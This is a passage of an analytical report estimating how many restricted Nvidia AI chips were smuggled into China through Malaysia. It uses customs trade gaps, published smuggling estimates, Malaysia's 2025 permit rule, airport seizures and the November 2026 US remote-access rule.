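Which of these prices to use depends on what importers declared to Chinese customs, normally the price they paid the foreign seller plus freight and insurance. If a broker in Kuala Lumpur sold servers to a Chinese company at the grey-market price, the declared value would include the broker's profit, and the gap would represent fewer chips. If the smuggler owned both the seller and the importer, it could declare a value close to the manufacturer's price and take its profit on a later sale inside China.

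Importers could also have understated the servers' value to save value-added tax. If they declared $300,000 servers at half their price, the gap would represent 168,000 H100s instead of 84,000.

The size of the grey-market premium during the period is unclear. Grunewald and Fist write that smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States. But in one sale on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer sold for more than $103 million in China, a premium of about 106%. In another, $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million, a premium of about 28%. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing the price of a smuggled server with that of a bare chip. The Malaysian order's price of $50,000 per chip is twice that of an H100 alone, but only a third more than the per-chip price of a $300,000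 server.

Malaysian customs' valuations of the servers it seized in 2026 also differ widely. The 30 servers in the October seizure that Fortune described were worth about $407,000 each. The 72 servers that officers found in June were worth roughly $180,000 each, according to figures in The Straits Times. If every server held eight chips, the gap would represent about 62,000 chips at the October value and 140,000 at the June value. Different chips or false invoices could explain the difference in server values.

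Prices from late 2026 are no guide to those in 2024–25. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million for B300 systems in early November. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found B300 servers for sale at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. In December, The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China's grey market* (2026) put an eight-chip B300 server at $3 million, but described this as only "more than double" the US price. Ferreira and The Star must be using very different US prices, since Ferreira's figures imply around $600,000 and The Star's US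 price could be as high as $1.5 million.

At $3 million per server, the gap would represent only 8,400 chips. That figure is not a sound estimate, because the servers in the customs data arrived before a crackdown and these prices came after it.

An estimate based on quantities, such as weight, would not depend on an assumed price. At 130 kilograms each, the 10,500 servers in the $300,000 example would weigh about 1,400 tonnes. If the weight missing from Malaysia's record were several times that, the servers would have to be cheaper than assumed, and many of them probably would not be AI servers.

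### How Epoch estimated the total

The gap can be compared with Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025 (90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million). The diversion and resale calculations behind that estimate should in principle roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold.

The diversion calculation starts with 12 alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that computing capacity. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed. It allowed for the possibility that some of the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips never reached China, and assumed that reporting on the cases was about 80% accurate (range 61% to 94%). It then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling.

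A rough estimate starts with three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of Megaspeed's (the midpoints of Epoch's ranges), plus all of the others, for a total of about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch's own median is somewhat lower, at 530,000. The detection rate has by far the largest effect, because dividing by 25% quadruples the figure.

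Epoch AI chose the detection rate partly by analogy with other offences, since investigators are thought to detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but tax evasion is a distant comparison. Epoch AI also gives the range of rates as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. In the rough calculation, the low end of the estimate is 191,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at a rate of 80% and 255,000 at 60%.

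In the resale calculation for 2024, mid-range values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 after allowing for buyers who bypass the vendors. But the assumed ranges are so wide that combining their lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while combining the highest gives 1.8 million. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20–200 vendors because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger vendors between April and July, when the H20 was banned. The Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in those months.

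Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn these ranges into an estimate. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median, and the central 90% of results form the interval.

Epoch then combined the two calculations by averaging their random results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000, because both calculations occasionally produce very high totals, which raise an average more than low totals lower it.

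Averaging the two calculations also narrowed the interval, raising its lower end to 290,000 from 180,000 and 230,000 in the separate calculations. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two calculations are unrelated. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the list of resale cases, and the same newspapers supplied much of the evidence for both, so the real lower end may be below 290,000.

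### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that, with a concerted effort, smugglers would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025, six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, and Grunewald and Fist had raised their median estimate for 2024 to about 140,000 chips. They modelled two smuggling routes, broke each into factors such as the number of vendors and the sales per vendor, and used press reports to set the values. They describe the result as a distribution of possible outcomes extrapolated from known cases, not a count of confirmed smuggling.

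ChinaTalk used the 2024 figure and ran a similar simulation for 2025. It estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 and 452,000 for the two years combined. This work must be from 2026, not April 2025 as Epoch AI states, because it accounts for the Supermicro charges. Before the charges, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000, so news of a single case raised it by 30%.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
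|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,000 to 770,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

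Some of the differences come from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 as one H100. Epoch AI calculates that they were equivalent to about 103,000 H100s, because CNAS assumed that a third of them were A100s. For 2025, Epoch's total was higher than ChinaTalk's because Epoch assumed a larger share of Blackwell chips.

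The three estimates are fairly close, but they do little to confirm one another. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number, and Epoch took its 2024 ranges for vendors and sales from CNAS. All three relied on many of the same articles in the Financial Times, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, also gave Epoch feedback on its study. If journalists misjudged the typical size of a vendor, for example, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

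### Newer figures

In autumn 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If the mix of chips was the same as in the Supermicro case, this would amount to about 420,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly two-thirds of Epoch's median for all smuggling. It is unclear how many of these chips came from Megaspeed. Dividing the reported value by the number of chips gives exactly $31,250 per chip, the same as Epoch's average for Supermicro, so someone may have calculated the number of chips from the value of the shipments.

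However, Grunewald notes that Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the company's chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found there. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, so the question remains open. If Nvidia is right, the case total drops from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents, and the rough version of Epoch's diversion calculation drops from 610,000 to about 430,000.

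The highest recent figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the power the chips need, and they can be converted to a number of chips using Grunewald's estimate that the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers need over 100 megawatts. At 100 megawatts for 80,000 chips, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents. This is above the top of Epoch's range, but Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the conversion is crude. By the same method, the trade gap would represent about 126 megawatts, or 8% of the SemiAnalysis figure.

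In October 2026, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. In global terms, this is close to Epoch AI's conclusion, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips, even if they made up a third of China's.

### The gap as a share of the total

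If the gap represents 150,000 H100s, it equals about 23% of Epoch's median estimate, 52% of the lower end of its range and 9% of the upper end. At the other prices in the first table, the gap equals about 10% to 31% of the median. So Malaysia could have been a major route without being the main one.

Adding the gap's 150,000 H100-equivalents to the 282,000 in known cases could count some servers twice. Epoch's list of cases includes about 129,000 H100-equivalents with a reported link to Malaysia, mostly Megaspeed's. If all of these reached China and are also in the gap, the combined total is about 303,000. If none are in the gap, it is 432,000. Finding the true figure within this range would require matching individual shipments.

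The overlap also offers a check on the detection rate. The Singapore fraud case and the $120 million order together involve about $510 million of hardware, or 16% of the gap. Adding Megaspeed's missing chips brings the total to $2.2 billion, or 70%. If the whole gap is smuggling, then between 16% and 70% of the smuggling through Malaysia has come to light, depending mainly on what happened at Megaspeed. That range is only slightly narrower than the 10% to 80% that Epoch assumed, but a reliable count of Megaspeed's chips would narrow it a great deal. If those chips are all still in Southeast Asia, known cases account for at most 16% of the gap, so either much of the smuggling has gone undetected or much of the gap is not smuggling.

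Customs data also provide a check on the lower end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers brought 150,000 through Malaysia, and at least half of the Supermicro hardware reached China through Thailand, the two routes account for about 220,000. That would leave only 70,000 for all other routes, including Japan, Indonesia, Vietnam and India, which is possible, but a higher total would be more likely. The gap is much less useful for checking the upper end, because it would not include servers that importers declared as coming from other countries or as other goods.

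The gap can also be checked against the growth in Epoch AI's model, which estimates that smugglers brought in about 1.7 times as many chips in 2025 as in 2024, and three times as much computing capacity. If the gap consists of smuggled servers and Malaysia's share of the trade stayed about the same, the gap's dollar value should have grown by a roughly similar factor. A larger gap in 2024 than in 2025 would suggest that smugglers used Malaysia mostly in the early part of the period, or that the model's growth estimate is wrong.

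## Export rules and what happened to the gap afterwards

Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of advanced AI chips on 14 July 2025, about five and a half months before the end of Epoch's two-year period. The rule helps test whether smuggling caused the gap between China's and Malaysia's records, because a gap caused by smuggling should have changed once the rule took effect, while one caused by different product codes for office servers should have stayed the same. The gap reportedly shrank after the rule, but several other things changed in the same months, and some of them could have narrowed the gap without any reduction in smuggling.

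### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the rule in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The rule took effect immediately and required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export, transship or transit high-performance US-origin AI chips.

That Act is mainly about weapons of mass destruction. It has a list of strategic items that need a permit, and the ministry had yet to decide whether to add advanced AI chips to that list. In the meantime, the ministry used section 12, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods. It requires traders who know or have reason to suspect that such goods will be used for a "restricted activity" to notify the ministry at least 30 days before shipping them.

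MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) sets out which chips the rule covers, based mainly on total processing performance. This is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule covers any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. It also covers computers that contain such chips, including complete servers. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, the chip limits match the American ones.

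An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the main limit. The H20 can perform 296 trillion and scores 2,368, just below 2,400, the score at which a chip of its density would need a permit. From April 2025, shipping an H20 server from Malaysia to China therefore required a US licence but, under these limits, no Malaysian permit.

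A permit application must include the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. The licence requirement matters most because, before July 2025, a Malaysian exporter who sent H100s to China without a US licence but declared them honestly broke only American law. After the change, the same exporter could not complete a Malaysian permit application.

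The ministry (MITI) also published its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, which confirms that the rule applies inside free industrial and commercial zones. It tells traders to watch for shell companies, large deals with unknown firms, goods bound for a free zone with no clear onward destination, and data centres that order unusually many chips without a clear purpose. The last warning sign closely resembles what US prosecutors say about Company-1 in the Supermicro case.

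Someone who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million, or about $5 million at late-2026 exchange rates. The profit from a single consignment could exceed that. On a $12 million consignment, the 28% mark-up in one of Epoch's resale cases would bring in $3.4 million, and the 106% mark-up in another would bring in about $13 million. Prison and the risk of losing the servers are probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

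### Doubts about how far the rule reaches

The ministry's announcement covers "all" shipments of US-origin chips, but its directive requires notice only when the trader knows or suspects a link to a restricted activity. The Act defines restricted activity as work on weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people who do such work. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim concludes that, on a plain reading, a trader without such a suspicion does not have to notify anyone. Baker McKenzie similarly questions whether traders must give notice of sales to Chinese technology companies that want the chips for ordinary AI applications.

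The guideline, however, suggests a broader reading of the permit requirement. Under it, traders should submit an assessment form whenever a product meets the technical limits or they can't tell whether it does, and the ministry then decides whether a permit is necessary. Malaysian customs officers seem to read the requirement broadly too. The Straits Times reported that re-exporting the servers they seized in June 2026 would have required a permit. But the shippers in that case had also made a false declaration, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to an honest exporter who had no reason to suspect a weapons programme.

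The announcement also refers to US-origin chips, while Rahmat Lim notes that the directive applies wherever the chips come from. The broader wording avoids a dispute over whether Nvidia's chips count as US-origin, since Nvidia designs them in the United States but has most of them made in Taiwan.

MITI updated the directive on 8 December 2025 without listing the changes. They were probably minor, since Rahmat Lim's summary from August 2025 gives the same nine product categories as the December text. The guideline combines two computer entries that the December text lists separately, but the limits are identical. There is little reason to expect that the revision affected trade.

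In July 2026, Malaysia notified the WTO of the permit requirement, which it justified partly under the security exception in world trade rules. The WTO (2026) record shows the requirement still active and the chips still "unlisted", so the ministry had apparently not moved them to the main list a year after announcing its review. Moving them would settle the doubt about weapons, because traders need a permit for listed items whatever they suspect about the buyer.

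### The reported narrowing

The size and timing of any fall in the gap are not established. Juniewicz's headline figures combine 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show whether the gap changed after the mid-July 2025 rule. They are consistent with a constant gap of about $170 million a month that vanished at that point, a gap that halved from about $148 million to $74 million a month, or an unchanged gap of $131 million a month.

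It would also matter which country's record had changed. Suppose that before the rule China recorded $200 million of servers a month from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $30 million going to China. After the rule, China records $80 million and Malaysia $5 million. The dollar gap has fallen from $170 million to $75 million, but China now records 16 times as much as Malaysia, up from about seven times. Fewer servers are arriving, and exporters are hiding a larger share of them. That is roughly what we would expect if the permits deterred some smugglers and made the others more careful.

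If the gap shrank because Malaysia's figure rose, there would have to be a different explanation, such as exporters starting to declare servers properly. Smugglers would have had little obvious reason to do that just as Malaysia began asking for a US licence, so a rise would suggest that lawful trade had made up much of the gap.

The rule's narrow coverage makes the test more useful. Ordinary office servers need no permit, so the rule gave their exporters no reason to change anything. If the fall was confined to servers with a high price per kilogram and began in July or August 2025, mistakes about origin and long-standing differences in coding would not explain it well. The Johor factories could still explain it, because lawful sales of Malaysian-made AI servers through Singapore would also need permits, and the 30-day notice alone could have delayed them.

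### What else changed in 2025

A fall in the summer of 2025 is harder to interpret because Malaysia's permits were not the only change that year.

| When | What changed | Why the gap might shrink |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The United States required a licence for the H20 | Lawful H20 servers stopped arriving |
| May 2025 | The United States said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Buyers no longer had to hurry, and Chinese companies could more easily keep servers abroad |
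| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list | A suspected source of smuggled servers lost its main supplier |
| July 2025 | Malaysia required permits | Smugglers stopped, changed routes or changed labels |
| August 2025 | The United States approved some H20 sales | Some buyers had a lawful alternative |
| Autumn 2025 | Chinese customs reportedly checked shipments for Nvidia chips | Importers began hiding servers as well |

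Of these, Megaspeed perhaps casts the most doubt on the permit explanation. If most of its missing processors went to China, they could account for a large part of the gap, and the gap might have shrunk in the second half of 2025 simply because Megaspeed was running out of servers. Nvidia's decision came only a few weeks before the Malaysian rule, so even monthly trade figures might not separate their effects. Individual customs declarations would, because they list the exporter.

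Smugglers could also have moved to other countries. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, for example, was importing Nvidia hardware as late as 2026. If this happened on a large scale, the gaps for countries such as Indonesia and Thailand should have grown as Malaysia's shrank. But a change of route would not always show up this way, because China's standard figures record where goods were made. A server made in a Johor factory and shipped to China through Bangkok would still count as an import from Malaysia and add to the Malaysian gap.

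The Malaysian route did not close completely. In late 2025, months after the permit rule began, Gigabyte shipped a Malaysian customer the GB300 rack that later turned up in Shanghai. In November 2026, WireScreen identified Chinese companies that offered restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of the companies said it had sourced the chips in Malaysia. A seller's claim is much weaker evidence than a serial number, but it suggests resellers still considered Malaysia a believable source.

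### Lawful alternatives to smuggling

Chinese buyers might have needed fewer smuggled servers because they could get computing power lawfully, but the loosening of US rules on sales to China mostly came too late to be the reason. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which formalised the change that made H200 licences easier to get, appeared in January 2026, and Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China by late February. The H20 approvals of August 2025 came early enough, but China was already restricting H20 imports, and an H20 is a poor substitute for a B200.

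A lesser-known loophole fits the timing better. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule made it possible to export advanced chips to Chinese companies outside China. About a year later, the department issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for those companies. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had. NTD reports that nobody knows how many chips were exported between the two announcements.

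The legal position during that year is disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Diffusion Rule had written earlier guidance into law, and that companies could not be sure which parts still applied once the government stopped enforcing it. But a Chinese company that thought it could put B200s in its own Malaysian data centre had less reason to pay a smuggler to bring them to China. If this reduced smuggling, Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia should have stayed high in the second half of 2025 while China's recorded imports from Malaysia fell. If both fell, a shortage of servers to divert is the more likely cause.

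### Chinese customs checks

Press reports in October 2025 described Chinese customs officers checking shipments for Nvidia chips at major ports. The officers reportedly looked first for chips that Nvidia had designed for China, such as the H20, and later also for other advanced chips. It is unclear exactly when the checks began or how thorough they were.

The checks matter because Epoch's reading of the gap depends on importers declaring smuggled servers honestly. Before the checks, an importer who declared an H100 server and paid the 13% value-added tax seemed to have little to fear from the Chinese state. Once officers began looking for Nvidia hardware, an importer who made the same declaration could lose the whole shipment. If the importer responded by declaring the server as something else, it would be missing from China's figures, and the exporter had already kept it out of Malaysia's.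 The gap would shrink by the server's full value even though the server still reached China.

Some owners were apparently not very worried about the checks. Shanghai Kezhan described its GB200 server to a government-owned lender at about the same time, although the server was already in China by then.

Timing and geography can both help distinguish the effect of the Chinese checks from that of the Malaysian permits. A drop in August or September 2025 would be too early for the checks, judging by press reports, while one that began in October or November would be rather late for the permits. Chinese officers also had no reason to single out servers from Malaysia, so their checks should have reduced recorded imports of expensive servers from every country at once.

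### The airport seizures

Malaysian customs officers have since caught two shipments at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The first, in June 2026, was 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million), listed in its papers as "computer components". Officers intercepted the second on 15 October and announced it on 28 October. It held 30 servers worth about $12 million, labelled as electrical components. According to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), the authorities were closing in on a syndicate they suspected of smuggling chips through the airport.

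The Straits Times and Fortune describe both shipments as bound for another place in Asia, which officials have not named. In the October case, officials also withheld the country the servers came from (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*). They have not named the manufacturer of the chips or the final recipient either. Officials have alleged only a false declaration and a missing permit, though China is an obvious guess for the destination given the prices there.

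Smuggling could continue while the trade gap shrinks if importers in China keep labels like these, because neither country would then count the goods as servers. Adding computer parts to the comparison might catch the June shipment but not the October one, which was labeled as electrical components. Those belong to a different chapter of the product codes, where $12 million would be too small to notice among the much larger trade in ordinary electronics.

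We don't know whether smugglers used such labels before the permit rule. If they always did, and importers in China always corrected them, the seizures don't help explain why the gap changed. The seizures would support the idea of a shift towards hiding on both sides only if the false labels were new or importers had stopped correcting them.

The two seizures were worth about $25 million together, less than six days of the average gap in 2024–25. If smuggling had continued at the rate implied by the whole gap, about $2 billion of servers would have passed through between July 2025 and October 2026, and customs would have caught little more than 1% of them. A low number of seizures can mean that few people are smuggling or that officers rarely catch them, so the seizures can't be used to estimate the amount of smuggling. They do show that some people were still trying to smuggle servers a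 year after the rule began.

### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order. Two of its measures directly affect Malaysia.

One rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS describes these as countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The rule also covers re-exports and transfers within a country. A Malaysian-owned data centre that wants H100s from Taiwan now needs US approval, which it generally did not before. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports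 the transaction, so a US cloud company can keep supplying its data centres in Johor without a licence for each shipment.

The other measure covers renting computing power abroad, which Chinese companies could generally do until November. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

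Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It equals only about 300 Blackwell B200s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips across several linked buildings.

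The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. A data centre needs a licence once it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Those that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January, so it could still revise the rule before the deadline. The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the checks that chip factories must make on some of their customers.

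Governments face pressure as well as companies. BIS warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status in the US export control system.

WireScreen says the rule came after reports that linked China's imports of restricted chips to companies in Malaysia and Singapore. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to diversion and the prospect of close scrutiny by Congress, which may also help explain the timing.

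### Arguments over the US rule

BIS calls the restriction on renting a logical extension of the existing controls. A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy 10,000 B200s for a data centre in Shanghai could, until November, rent the same chips in Johor and train the same model on them. If the aim is to limit the models that Chinese companies can build, for fear of their use in weapons, espionage or cyberattacks, it makes little sense to control where the chips are and ignore who uses them. This argument is stronger the more renting there was, and Malaysia had a great deal. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That is about 700 megawatts, while the chips that the entire trade gap might represent would use roughly 126 megawatts. Some of the 700 megawatts must run ordinary computers, but renting was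 probably a much larger source of computing power for Chinese companies than smuggling through Malaysia.

The argument for the five-country licence is that the previous system was weak because it left most of the checking to sellers. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly deceived the company's compliance staff with false leases and dummy servers, and shipments stopped only when the Commerce Department stepped in. A licence lets officials ask questions before the servers leave. But officials can also fall for false documents, and they will now have far more to review.

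The exemption for American companies may be a weak point. A front like the alleged fake property company in the Florida case might qualify for it, at least until someone examined the reports suppliers must file. Smugglers could also move again, since Japan and India, both suspected routes, are not among the five countries.

Another objection is that the two measures may partly work against each other. Chinese companies can get the same computing power by renting servers or buying smuggled ones, so a company that loses its rented servers in Johor may be willing to pay more for smuggled ones. Prices in China were already very high by early December, when The Star reported servers priced at $3 million, "if you can find one". High prices and shortages suggest that the controls were restricting supply, but they also increase the reward for smuggling in a server.

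The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the past contestable, particularly those on the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule. An operator that believed it was following the law in 2025 may now have to defend what it did then. The firm also suggests that companies consider sending comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres.

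BIS (2026) stated in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to process the licences and answer questions about the rule.

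### Effects on Malaysian data centres

The rule affected an industry that had grown very quickly. Teoh reports that Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion) of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, which was 43.9% of all approved investment in the country. In 2021, approved data-centre investment was RM1.25 billion, or 0.4% of the total.

The damage began before the rule appeared. By the week of 10 November, bankers had halted about half of the financing for new projects, and they expected the delays to last up to six months. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion. The expected US controls do not fully explain the fall, because investors were also worried about how much of YTL Power's business came from Megaspeed. One investment banker told Teoh that no lender would lend to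 a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it.

Operators now have to find out who their customers are. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users or license imports of AI chips, so the government has little information to give them. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some details about customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of their services. That limit will not help much under the new rule, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s could give 49% of them to Chinese customers and still be more than six times over the US threshold.

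Data centres that fail to get licences by February will have to replace their Chinese customers or leave servers idle. The investment banker told Teoh that data-centre companies said demand still exceeded supply. If so, other tenants may take the space. Without new tenants, some owners will have expensive machines and loans to repay, while buyers in China offer well above the American price for the machines.
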